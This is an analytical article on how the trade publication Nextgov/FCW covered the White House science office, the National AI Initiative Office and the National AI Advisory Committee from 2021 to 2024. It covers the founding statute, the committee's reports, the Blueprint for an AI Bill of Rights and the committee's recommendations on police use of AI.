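# Nextgov/FCW's coverage of the White House science office, the National AI Initiative Office and the National AI Advisory Committee

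## The three bodies, the law behind them and the publication

Nextgov/FCW is an American trade publication that covers how the federal government buys, uses and makes policy on technology. Since 2021 it has covered three bodies that coordinate the government's work on artificial intelligence or advise on it. The first two are the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National AI Initiative Office (the Initiative Office), which is part of OSTP. The third, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), is a panel of outside experts whom the commerce secretary appoints. None of them regulates anyone, and they mostly produce plans and recommendations, so a reader of the coverage needs to know how much legal weight those carry.

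OSTP is by far the oldest of the three bodies. Congress created it in 1976, within the Executive Office of the President, to advise the president on how science and technology affect domestic and foreign affairs and to coordinate research programs across the agencies. That description comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The survey counts ten executive-branch groups with some part in overseeing federal AI or advising on it, so OSTP, the Initiative Office and NAIAC share this work with other groups.

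### The Act and the veto

The Initiative Office and NAIAC both come from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act). Congress passed it as one division of the annual defense authorization bill, which routinely includes measures that have little to do with the military. President Trump vetoed the bill on December 23, 2020. In his message, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), he did not mention AI. He objected that the bill did not change Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He also objected to its provisions on renaming military bases and its limits on withdrawing troops.

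The House voted 322–87 to override Trump's veto and the Senate followed by 81–13, according to the Speaker's Press Office's *Pelosi Statement on Congress's Veto Override of National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). The bill became law on January 1, 2021. Congress had not overridden any of his earlier vetoes, as Axios' *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill* (2021) noted. The veto is poor evidence that Trump was hostile to the AI provisions, because his White House launched the Initiative Office eleven days after the override, with some fanfare and its own seal, as VentureBeat (2021) reported.

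The Act is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2021, Public Law 116-283. That law is sometimes called the "2020 NDAA", which sends people to the wrong statute because defense authorization acts are named for the fiscal year they cover. The NDAA for fiscal 2020 is Public Law 116-92, which Trump signed in December 2019, as the Office of the Federal Register's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) records. It created neither the Initiative Office nor NAIAC. The "2020" is part of the AI division's own short title. Congress wrote the division in 2020, and it took effect on January 1, 2021.

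### What the Act requires

The Act's first operative section requires the president to establish a "National Artificial Intelligence Initiative". The Initiative is a program of federal research funding, education, standards work and coordination among agencies, including the military and the intelligence services. It ends in January 2031, ten years after enactment, unless Congress extends it.

Section 5102 deals with the office that is to run it. (In the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the official compilation of federal law, this is section 9412 of title 15, and section 5104 on NAIAC is section 9414.) The director of OSTP must set up the Initiative Office, or designate an existing office for the purpose, and appoint its director. That director then has four duties:

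- to give technical and administrative support to NAIAC and to a committee of federal agencies;
- to serve as the point of contact on federal AI activity for agencies, companies, universities, state governments and others;
- to hold regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organizations;
- to promote access across the government to the technology and expertise that the Initiative produces.

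The office must have "sufficient staff", though the Act sets no number, and it may borrow people from other agencies. OSTP's director must also send Congress a yearly estimate of what the office's work will cost. In that subsection the drafters called it the "Initiative Coordination Office", a name that isn't in the Act's definitions and is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

Section 5102 does not authorize the Initiative Office to give agencies orders. The White House statement that VentureBeat quoted at the launch described the office as "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy, a much broader role than its four duties. Section 5103 assigns the coordination to the interagency committee. OSTP's director co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, which rotate yearly. The committee writes the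 strategic plan for AI research, revises it at least every three years and proposes a joint budget.

Under Section 5104, the commerce secretary establishes NAIAC after consulting the director of OSTP, the secretaries of defense, energy and state, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The commerce secretary alone appoints the members. They must come from a range of institutions, including universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil society groups, and the secretary must consider candidates suggested by Congress, industry, scientific bodies and the police.

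Congress gave the committee thirteen subjects on which to advise the president and the Initiative Office. Six concern the Initiative itself: its progress, whether it needs updating, how it divides its money, whether its strategic plan works, how well it is managed, and whether it pays enough attention to ethics, safety and similar issues. The other seven are American competitiveness, the state of the science, the workforce, the use of AI in government operations, cooperation with allies, legal accountability and rights, and the benefits of AI for different regions of the country. Under the state of the science, Congress asked specifically about progress toward artificial general intelligence, an unusual phrase in a federal statute in 2020. The list is broad enough that the committee's mandate covers almost any question in AI policy.

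The committee's chair must also set up a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement (the Law Enforcement Subcommittee). It must advise the president on four topics: bias, including whether police use of facial recognition needs more oversight or limits; data security and police access to data; ways for agencies to adopt AI while limiting abuse; and legal standards that protect privacy, civil rights and disability rights. Its advice is not addressed to police departments, most of which answer to cities and counties.

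NAIAC must submit a report to the president and ten committees of Congress at least once every three years. The first was due within a year of enactment, by January 1, 2022, but the committee missed that date because it had no members. GAO dates its establishment to April 2022, when the secretary named the first members, and its first report, the Year 1 Report, is dated May 2023. The mandate has remained in law through two changes of president. The United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, as certified by the Government Publishing Office in August 2025, has the same thirteen subjects and the same subcommittee as the 2021 law.

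### The route of a recommendation

NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, which the Commerce Department filed in September 2024, sets the committee's working rules. It allows nine to 35 members, who serve without pay at the commerce secretary's discretion, usually for three years. The secretary also picks the chair and vice chair.

A handful of members normally draft a recommendation in a working group or subcommittee. The charter forbids these subgroups to advise the president, the Initiative Office or the commerce secretary directly, and the full committee must deliberate and agree before anything goes out. This holds for the Law Enforcement Subcommittee too. Its role under the Act is simply to advise the president, but the charter requires it to do so "through the Committee". A proposal on facial recognition therefore needs the approval of a panel that includes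 technology executives and academics as well as the subcommittee's own specialists.

The full committee then considers it at a public meeting and votes. A quorum is a simple majority of the members without a conflict of interest, or half if the membership is an even number, so at its maximum size of 35 the committee could conduct business with 18 members present.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes measurement and technical standards, provides NAIAC with about $750,000 a year and the time of two full-time employees. It also supplies the "designated federal officer", a government employee whom every federal advisory committee must have. This officer calls or approves each meeting, approves the agenda, attends throughout and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest. The charter requires at least two meetings a year, and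 none can take place without the officer. NIST's support is administrative, and a NAIAC recommendation is not a NIST position. NIST also publishes its own AI guidance, so the two are easy to confuse.

The committee sends its required reports to the commerce secretary, who delivers them to the president and Congress. The charter describes this as an administrative step, and nothing in it lets the secretary rewrite the reports.

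Once NAIAC delivers its recommendations, the administration has few legal obligations and need not adopt any of them. The charter makes the committee's role "solely" advisory. The Initiative Office has to support the committee's work but has no duty to adopt its advice. The Act's only instruction to weigh that advice applies to the interagency committee, which must "take into consideration" NAIAC's recommendations along with existing reports and the views of universities, states and industry. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on such panels, also requires a response to public reports from committees that advise the president. Within a year of such a report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what the administration proposes to do about it, or why it will do nothing.

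A headline that NAIAC has called for something describes the opinion of a few dozen appointed experts. If an agency later does what they asked, the committee may not have caused it, because many of its proposals were already circulating in Congress, in the agencies or among the members' own employers. Establishing the committee's influence requires an official who credits it or a document that cites it.

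### What reporters can attend and read

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 out of concern that outsiders were advising the government in private. A committee under that law must announce its meetings in advance in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, keep minutes and accept written statements from the public. It must also let the public attend unless an official finds a legal ground for closing the session. Under NAIAC's charter, the public can also inspect documents the committee receives or produces, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Reporters can therefore cover the committee's debates, drafts and votes without a source inside the government.

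This openness has gaps. The open-meeting rule generally does not cover subcommittees that report only to their parent committee, so much of the drafting happens in private. Members who serve as individual experts file financial disclosures, which matter because the panel includes company executives, but the forms are confidential. A member who mentions the committee while speaking publicly in a personal capacity must add that the views are not the committee's, and a careful reporter will include that distinction. Public access also depends on the committee holding meetings, and in July 2026 NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed none and offered the names of current members only on request.

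As ordinary parts of the White House, OSTP and the Initiative Office have no comparable duty to deliberate in public. Even GAO's auditors could not get a meeting with OSTP for their 2025 survey and received only written comments. This skews coverage toward the committee, which has the least power of the three bodies but is the easiest to report on. To learn what the White House made of the committee's advice, reporters usually have to rely on interviews, official statements or leaks.

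### Nextgov/FCW

Nextgov and FCW were separate publications until 2023. FCW began in 1987 as a print weekly, Federal Computer Week, and Nextgov started online in 2008. They competed until September 2021, when GovExec, a Washington media and marketing company that already owned Nextgov, bought FCW. For a time afterward, Nextgov covered emerging technology and FCW covered procurement and policy. In May 2023, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) told readers in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* that the two would become one publication "in the coming weeks". The editors gave no exact day, so the merger is best dated to mid-2023. Earlier stories, including those from 2021 and 2022, ran under one name or the other.

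Nextgov/FCW's readers are mainly federal officials and the contractors who sell to them. GovExec (2024) claimed to reach 3.3 million "government influencers" a month, a marketing figure it gave without explaining its method. In the same notice, it accurately described itself as both a news organization and a sales and marketing intelligence company. GovExec's *2023 Editorial Calendars* (2023), a brochure for advertisers, offered sponsors of Nextgov and FCW e-books at least 150 "leads" (contact details of possible customers). It listed AI among the topics for both titles and marked an AI workshop that May as already sold.

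GovExec also sells sponsored articles. Its undated flyer, *Native Advertising*, offers a custom piece of 500 to 800 words, placed in the "editorial news river", the stream of stories down the page. Rose (2025), a GovExec vice president, wrote in *Make News, Not Noise* that sponsored content appeals to marketers because it benefits from a "halo effect" on a trusted news site. Rose also reported that half the public-sector professionals in the company's survey do not usually click on such links. Readers should look for a sponsor's label before treating a page on the site as reporting. The sale of sponsored content also helps explain why the news stories so often turn to what a policy will mean for agencies and their suppliers, though none of this is evidence that an advertiser influenced a story about OSTP or NAIAC.

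GovExec's other titles include Government Executive, which covers the management of the federal workforce, Defense One, which covers the military, and Washington Technology. Washington Technology's *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations* (2023) acknowledged that the titles share resources, and stories by Nextgov/FCW reporters also run on the sites of Government Executive and Defense One. A search can therefore return the same article two or three times under different mastheads. The duplicates are useful when one copy has gone missing, but they are not independent confirmation.

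Independent checks have to come from outside the company. The main rivals on this beat are FedScoop and MeriTalk, trade outlets that cover the same agencies for much the same readers. Nextgov/FCW has a link to MeriTalk through Jessie Bur, a former MeriTalk reporter whom GovExec put in charge of Nextgov/FCW in November 2024.

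## 2021–2022: the new office, its first advisers and the AI Bill of Rights

### A launch in the last days of a presidency

OSTP launched the Initiative Office on January 12, 2021, eight days before Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump as president. Nextgov's *White House Launches ‘Central Hub’ for Artificial Intelligence Research and Policymaking* (2021) drew almost entirely on the White House's announcement, including its explanation of the eagle on the new office's seal. The story quoted only Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, in a statement "to Nextgov". Kratsios called the office a "central hub" that would be integral to federal AI work for many years to come. The announcement already contained all of those phrases, so his statement added little beyond a named source.

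Nextgov's story described the law correctly. It placed the Act in the defense authorization for fiscal 2021 and explained the veto and the override. It quoted the phrase "overseeing and implementing" and attributed it to the White House, then described the office as a streamlined point of contact, which is much closer to its statutory duties. The last line is weaker because Nextgov reported that "experts" expected AI to remain a priority under Biden but named none of them.

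Much of the announcement was about existing programs, including a 2018 committee of federal agencies, a 2019 executive order and research institutes from 2020. The Act wrote these into law, which the outgoing administration presented as bipartisan support for its record. Nextgov relayed the list and remarked drily that the administration had been "explicit about steering" the earlier work.

Neither the announcement nor Nextgov's story named the office's director, Lynne Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee who was already deputy US chief technology officer. FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* identified her as founding director, and MeriTalk's *White House Launches National AI Initiative Office* took the news from an OSTP tweet. VentureBeat added that she had recently negotiated US membership of the Global Partnership on AI, through which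 democratic countries coordinate policy.

The Associated Press later called Parker "America's first AI czar" in an interview that The Republic carried. The title overstates the job's authority. ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), a notice from a computer scientists' association, explained that the interagency committee oversaw her office.

She kept the post under Biden. In July 2021 she co-chaired the first meeting of a 12-member task force set up to plan a shared national resource for AI researchers, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021).

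### Choosing the first advisers

NAIAC took longer to get started. The Commerce Department called for nominations in September 2021, and that month Nextgov's *Nominations for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Are Flowing In* reported more than 65 submissions in just over a week. Jennifer Huergo, NIST's public affairs director, gave Nextgov the figure directly. The story is more useful than the launch report because it contains a fact that the reporter apparently got by asking.

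The count of 65 submissions is evidence only of early interest, because it combined applications with nominations and was made more than a month before the October 25 deadline. It works out to about seven submissions for each seat on a committee of nine, the required minimum, but fewer than three for each of the 27 seats Commerce eventually filled. Neither Commerce's announcement of the appointments nor Nextgov's story about them included a final total.

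Huergo also explained in Nextgov's coverage that NIST would collect the names and pass candidates to the commerce secretary, who would appoint the members. That account was correct, but Nextgov misreported the process seven months later.

Nextgov's April 2022 story *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* listed each appointee and their employer. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic. Seven came from universities and six from nonprofit groups such as Data & Society, a research institute. The other two came from BSA, a software trade association, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the labor federation. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI became chair, and James Manyika of Google became vice chair.

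If BSA counts as industry, industry held 13 of the 27 seats, one short of a majority. Nobody on the list worked for a federal laboratory, although the Act says members should come from such laboratories, among other places. Nextgov printed the names but mentioned neither point.

Nearly everything in the story comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release. Excluding the headline and the list of members, roughly half of the words are quotations from Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, and Alondra Nelson, who was then leading OSTP. Nextgov credited the release for Graves's remarks but not for Nelson's, which also came from it, so a reader could think Nextgov had interviewed her. The story also repeats the release's error in her title, which leaves "Policy" out of "Office of Science and Technology Policy". It quotes no committee member and nobody outside the government.

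Nextgov's wording was worse than the release's where the two differed. The line under the headline said the committee "elected" its first members, although the first paragraph correctly used "appointment", as the release did. Nextgov also wrote that NAIAC would advise "federal agencies", where Commerce had named the Initiative Office.

Nextgov made a more serious error about policing. It wrote that the Law Enforcement Subcommittee would "provide oversight against civil liberty abuses", but Commerce had written only that the subcommittee would advise the president. "Oversight" suggests that the subcommittee can investigate a police force or demand its records, and it can do neither.

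Nextgov also left out the date of the first meeting, May 4, which Commerce had announced along with a public webcast. MeriTalk covered the meeting, where Vogel set up five working groups. Each member was to serve on two of them.

### Parker leaves

In August 2022 Parker announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving the government that week. FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step* (2022) reported that she was leaving and that her successor was unknown. A Nextgov or FCW report of her departure is hard to find, though either may have run one.

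An OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that Parker had been on loan from the University of Tennessee for four years, under a law that lets agencies borrow university staff, and would return there in time for the new academic year. The spokesperson's account gave no sign of a policy dispute. Parker had been the National AI Initiative Office's only director, and NAIAC later criticized the vacancy. She returned to the White House in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Lynne Parker Departs White House OSTP*, which reported her second departure.

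After she left office, the Nextgov editor Aaron Boyd interviewed her about AI policy at an event series run by Nextgov and Defense One. The company's podcast, GovExec Daily (2022), carried the interview in October 2022.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022. It is a white paper with five principles and a longer technical companion on how to apply them. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, the OSTP officials who announced it, set out the principles as protections that everyone in the United States should have:

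- **Safe and effective systems.** People should not be exposed to automated systems that are dangerous or do not work.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should treat people equitably, and their designers should build them to do so.
- **Data privacy.** Protections should come built in, and people should have a say in how others use their data.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributes to a decision about them.
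- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix a problem.

The cases behind these principles were mostly about public services and civil rights. Nelson and colleagues mentioned older people who lost health benefits after a change to an algorithm, students wrongly accused of cheating because of monitoring software, and fathers wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

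Unlike the Bill of Rights in the US Constitution, which courts enforce, the Blueprint is not law, despite its name. According to the disclaimer in the White House's *About This Document*, it does not bind the public or federal agencies, and its principles do not limit any lawful government activity, including law enforcement and intelligence work. OSTP gave police use of facial recognition as one of its reasons for writing the Blueprint, but the Blueprint does not restrict that use.

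Nextgov's *New Biden AI Framework a 'Blueprint' for Future Regulations* (2022) described the framework as "only a guidebook", with no legal penalties or enforcement. Organizations could choose whether to follow it, and the White House hoped that legislators would later turn some of it into law.

The sourcing was thin, though. Every quotation came from an unnamed White House spokesperson on a press call the day before publication, and no critic or agency official appeared. Nextgov also described the principles as the product of a partnership with "industry experts", while OSTP's account of its year of consultation included workers, high school students, community activists and civil servants as well as businesses.

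Federal News Network's *White House AI ‘Bill of Rights’ sets higher bar for agencies* told much the same federal readership that the administration was "setting a higher bar" for them. Agencies were free to ignore the Blueprint, which makes the claim hard to justify from that document alone, but it had some basis in the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), which listed what individual agencies were doing. Some of those measures carried legal weight. The health department had proposed a rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex model made the decision. Both relied on powers the agencies already had. Other items were older than the Blueprint, such as guidance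 from May 2022 on hiring software and disability.

Three months later, Steve Mills and Sean Singer of Boston Consulting Group pushed agencies harder in Nextgov's *White House Blueprint is the Starting Point for Building Responsible AI* (2023). They argued that every federal agency was probably using systems "subject to the blueprint", because OSTP's definition of an automated system was broad enough to include basic statistics. The Blueprint is voluntary guidance, so "subject to" is the wrong phrase. They also quoted only half of the test for which systems it covers. An automated system must also be one that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and much routine statistical work could not.

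They also recommended more money, training and governance for responsible AI, citing their firm's own survey, in which 61% of public-sector managers named a lack of funding and resources as a significant obstacle. Consultants sell this kind of advice, but Nextgov labeled the article as commentary and identified both men's employer, so careful readers could see their commercial interest.

House Republicans criticized the Blueprint on different grounds in January 2023, when NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on a similar subject. In a letter reported by FedScoop, they argued that NIST had used a longer and more open process, with workshops and several public drafts, and that the two documents sent conflicting messages. FedScoop later reported the reply from OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, who said that both documents had critical roles and that the White House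 and NIST were working closely together.

### Did agencies follow it?

In a November 2022 Lawfare article, *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, Alex Engler dismissed the complaint that the Blueprint was toothless. He pointed out that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth", and that any enforcement would come from agencies with their own legal powers. He thought their work on credit, hiring and health care was real progress, but he criticized federal law enforcement for doing almost nothing and the White House for setting out no plan to coordinate the rest.

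In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) examined the public records of the 15 federal departments, starting in October 2023, to measure their response to the Blueprint. Only five (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had mentioned it by name. Twelve, including those five, had done work since its release that fit at least one of its principles.

The figure of twelve is uncertain. It implies three exceptions, but a footnote lists only two, Interior and Transportation, and the conclusion calls Transportation the "lone laggard". Any of these counts would still support the finding that most departments did something relevant.

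The study could not establish whether the departments acted because of the Blueprint. Many had started earlier. The health department published an AI strategy in January 2021 (the study cites a Nextgov story for the appointment of the department's first chief AI officer), and the Energy Department released a guide to managing AI risks two months before the Blueprint came out. Treasury appointed a responsible AI official two months after the Blueprint, but under a binding Trump executive order of December 2020. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public attention that followed gave every department another reason to act.

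Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint seemed to have had a "limited to non-existent impact" across the departments. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that it left few traces in public documents. As they concede, officials who follow optional guidance have no reason to cite it, so a department that built the five principles into its purchasing rules without citing the Blueprint could look the same in these records as one that never read it. The count of 15 also excludes independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which were doing some of the most forceful work on Engler's list. Finding out what the Blueprint changed would have required extensive interviews with the officials concerned, and nobody had done them when the study appeared.

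## 2023–2024: the committee's reports to President Biden

### One report, announced twice

Nextgov ran two stories about NAIAC's first report in 2023, two months apart, and a reader who finds both could reasonably think there were two reports. In April, *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* reported that the committee had released its "inaugural report" that Tuesday. In June, *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* reported that the committee had delivered its first report to President Biden, but did not mention the April release.

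Both stories are about the same report, which was still a draft in April. NIST announced in the Federal Register that the purpose of the April 25 meeting was to discuss the committee's "effort to develop" the report. In remarks for that meeting, published by NIST (2023), the speaker looked forward to reading the final version. The next day, the moderator of a panel at Brookings (2023), a Washington think tank, said that the committee had released a draft and that a final report would follow. The trade magazine Government Technology also called it a draft.

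The report's text changed at least slightly before the committee finished it. MeriTalk counted 13 objectives and 23 recommended actions in April, while NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), dated May, has 14 and 24. The final version also adds a preposition to a sentence that both MeriTalk and Nextgov quoted, about a "lack of clarity" over who leads the government's AI work. Nextgov's April story is still a fair guide to the final report, but it should have called the text a draft.

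### Leadership in April, balance in June

The April story was mainly about leadership posts. The committee wanted the White House to appoint a director of the Initiative Office, a post vacant since Lynne Parker left in August 2022, and a US chief technology officer, a post Biden had never filled. It also wanted a "chief responsible AI officer" for the whole government and a senior official for AI in each agency. Nextgov did not give the committee's reason for wanting the agency officials. Under a 2020 executive order, agencies already had to name someone to coordinate their AI work, but they could choose junior staff with little authority.

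The story's best reporting concerns the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The committee had found one attorney listed under the division's AI program and supported a budget request for 15 more, as part of a $4.45 million increase. Nextgov reported that the figure of one attorney was from fiscal 2022. It found in the department's latest budget documents that Congress had funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal 2023 and that the division now wanted 25. The 16 positions matched the one existing attorney plus the 15 requested, so Congress had apparently already funded the committee's request, but the final report, dated a month later, still included it.

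The June story relied more on a press release, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, which supplied its main quotation and its list of the committee's new focus areas. The story's headline is also misleading, because "regulatory" was Nextgov's word. In the release, Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, spoke of a balance "between innovation and risk", and the report's introduction is about weighing AI's benefits against its dangers. None of the 24 actions would impose a new rule directly on AI developers. The closest are suggestions that the government use contracts and funding conditions to encourage companies to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and that it consider whether civil rights investigators need more power to demand company documents.

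When Nextgov asked, NIST spokesperson Rich Press said it was up to the president and the Initiative Office to decide what to do with the committee's recommendations. According to the committee, the office had no director.

| Theme of the report | Objectives | Actions | April story | June story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Vacant posts, new AI officers, NIST's framework, civil rights lawyers | Vacant posts, the Initiative Office's funding, a new AI officer, a technology council |
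| Research | 3 | 3 | Nothing | A passing mention |
| Workforce | 2 | 6 | Staffing and training in government | The effect of AI on jobs |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Nothing | A passing mention |

No news story could cover 24 actions properly. HSToday, a homeland security publication, went through the objectives one by one, and its story reads like an abstract. But Nextgov left out some details that would have strengthened its own theme. For most of its existence, the Initiative Office had run on the equivalent of three full-time employees, all borrowed from elsewhere, and the committee asked for at least six permanent ones. The committee also proposed that at least three agencies try NIST's framework and report back within a year. Neither story mentioned the planned National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

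Both stories also left out that the report did not cover AI in criminal justice, a gap the chair and vice chair had pointed out in their opening letter. The report omitted the subject because the Law Enforcement Subcommittee required by the Act had only just gained members.

### The members who wanted more

The other important omission was a disagreement inside the committee. Several members submitted a separate statement for the report. Data & Society, whose executive director, Janet Haven, sat on the committee, republished the statement. According to Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, the text comes from the public draft, so reporters could have read it in April.

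These members supported many of the recommendations but considered them too tactical. They had wanted the committee to base all its work on a framework of rights, such as OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and they called the report's references to the Blueprint "insufficient". They argued that civil and human rights should come before corporate concerns. They also argued that agency initiatives and executive orders could not provide enough protection, given the money, data and talent AI companies had, and that Congress needed to legislate, beginning with a general data privacy law. They wanted audits in the public interest, protection for workers when employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them, and immediate work on criminal justice.

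The final report describes its contents as the consensus of the full committee, and its introduction lists "core beliefs" that closely follow the Blueprint's five principles. Members therefore disagreed less about whether rights mattered than about whether rights should determine the recommendations. The introduction endorses data privacy, for example, but none of the 24 actions calls for a privacy law. The dissenting members also wrote that the public deserved to see the committee's differences, but readers who relied on Nextgov saw only a panel that appeared united and wanted more staff.

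### OSTP's own plan

Meanwhile, on May 23, 2023, OSTP released an updated national strategic plan for AI research and development, the first revision since 2019. The plan kept the eight existing strategies, on subjects such as long-term research, safety and the workforce, and added a ninth on international collaboration. It guides federal research spending and places no duties on companies. OSTP also asked the public what the country's AI priorities should be, with responses due in July.

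### From staffing to safety

After spending a year on one report, the committee switched to short memos. An archived copy of NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* page lists ten recommendations from August to December 2023, on subjects from AI literacy to government purchasing. Several were about what the government should do when AI systems fail or cause harm.

The most ambitious report was NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023). It proposed an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team", with the Commerce Department leading a group of sponsoring agencies. The team would keep a current list of AI-specific incidents and risks, help developers test their systems, and coordinate the response when something went wrong. It would also spread good practice, help train federal staff, and work with researchers and foreign partners. The committee's examples of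 risks included deepfake videos, systems that leak personal information, and AI's effect on the stability of financial markets.

The committee's model was the Computer Emergency Response Team, a computer security group that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up in the 1980s inside an existing federally funded research center. The team had basic capabilities within months. NAIAC wanted the same arrangement because such a center can handle both classified work and companies' confidential information, while an ordinary agency or a trade group would struggle to do both. The committee acknowledged the existing incident databases, public hacking exercises and voluntary company pledges, but considered them too piecemeal to replace a permanent institution.

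The analogy is only partly helpful. A response team can often tell everyone to install a patch for a security flaw, but some of the harms on NAIAC's list, such as market instability, have no equivalent remedy. The memo also did not specify a budget or whether companies would have to report anything.

In November the committee recommended adverse event reporting, which would supply some of the information such a team would need. In such a system, companies, users and people who have been harmed report failures of products already in use to a responsible institution. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites NAIAC's work for the point that these reports can reveal new kinds of risk, one of the main reasons to collect them. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, later argued that a system could start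 small, without a new agency or much money.

Reports of this kind can expose a failure that nobody thought to test for. They are much less useful for working out how common the failure is, because that also requires knowing how often people used the system without trouble. Companies also have an obvious reason not to report failures if reporting is voluntary.

The government meanwhile created a US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop ways of testing AI. In December, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) asked for "hard funding" so that the institute could hire full-time researchers and buy computing power. A consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups was to help, but the committee warned against having these volunteers alone lead sensitive or critical work. The committee noted that Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own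 institute but named no figure for the American one, though some of the research bodies it offered as models had budgets of about $100 million or more.

NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), published in May, addressed what such an institute should study. The committee heard from 15 experts, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several universities, and concluded that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on the model itself. A language model can work as designed and still help a criminal write convincing phishing emails. The committee compared this with Chernobyl and the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907, where organizational failures mattered as well as engineering ones.

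The committee found that evidence was limited across the field. It cited estimates that safety accounted for 2% of AI research and that 86% of generative AI evaluations measured what a system could do, rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. It also described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", a May 2024 judgment that it attributed to two of its witnesses, Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

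The committee recommended that the institute treat safety broadly, covering near-term and long-term risks and both simple and advanced systems, and that the government pay for more research, especially on social effects. The argument against a narrow definition is sound, since a car safety regulator who tested only engines would miss the causes of most accidents. But the committee did not say what should come first if money was short, and a new institute with an uncertain budget would have to choose. The breadth also looks like a way to accommodate members who disagreed about priorities. The contributors included Haven and people from Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce.

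### Police use of AI

The Law Enforcement Subcommittee, chaired by University of Florida law professor Jane Bambauer, began work in August 2023. Its members included an assistant police chief from Miami, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, and executives from the data analysis company Palantir and from Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition. In a first-year report published by NAIAC (2024), the subcommittee identified 13 legal and ethical issues, but its 2024 recommendations were narrower and more practical.

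It started with the AI use case inventories, the lists of AI applications that federal agencies must publish. The Justice Department's list for 2022 was one page long and contained only an FBI system for sorting crime tips. It omitted facial recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade and which GAO had found was also used significantly by the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals and the firearms bureau. Yet GAO had judged that the department complied with the inventory rules. The subcommittee explained in NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (2024) that the rules exempted "sensitive" uses and let the department decide what was sensitive.

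The subcommittee proposed a strong presumption in favor of disclosure. An agency could withhold details that would seriously damage a current investigation or endanger someone, but it would still have to disclose that it used that type of tool. Its chief AI officer would have to approve each omission, with some form of oversight. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024) proposed narrowing a second exemption. NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High Risk AI* (2024) would make agencies write a policy for each tool that could affect people's safety or rights, and publish the policy if the tool belonged in the inventory.

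FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* included details that the documents lack. Farhang Heydari, a subcommittee member, told FedScoop that the police inventories had seemed "quite thin". The article also reported that agencies had recently added some entries, including the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's software for analyzing images and video.

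The next proposal, NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024), called for agencies to publish yearly figures on how much they use such tools. Six subcommittee members approved it on April 5, with three absent, according to NAIAC minutes (2024). The idea came partly from a trip to Florida. Bambauer told FedScoop that the Miami police had said they used facial recognition "around 40" times a year, which changed her impression that the technology might be tracking everyone. She added that frequent use could make an apparently low-risk tool more worrying.

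The Miami number shows both the value and the limits of such summaries. It makes mass surveillance by that department look less likely, but it doesn't show how many searches identified the wrong person. The department also supplied the number, and its assistant chief sat on the subcommittee.

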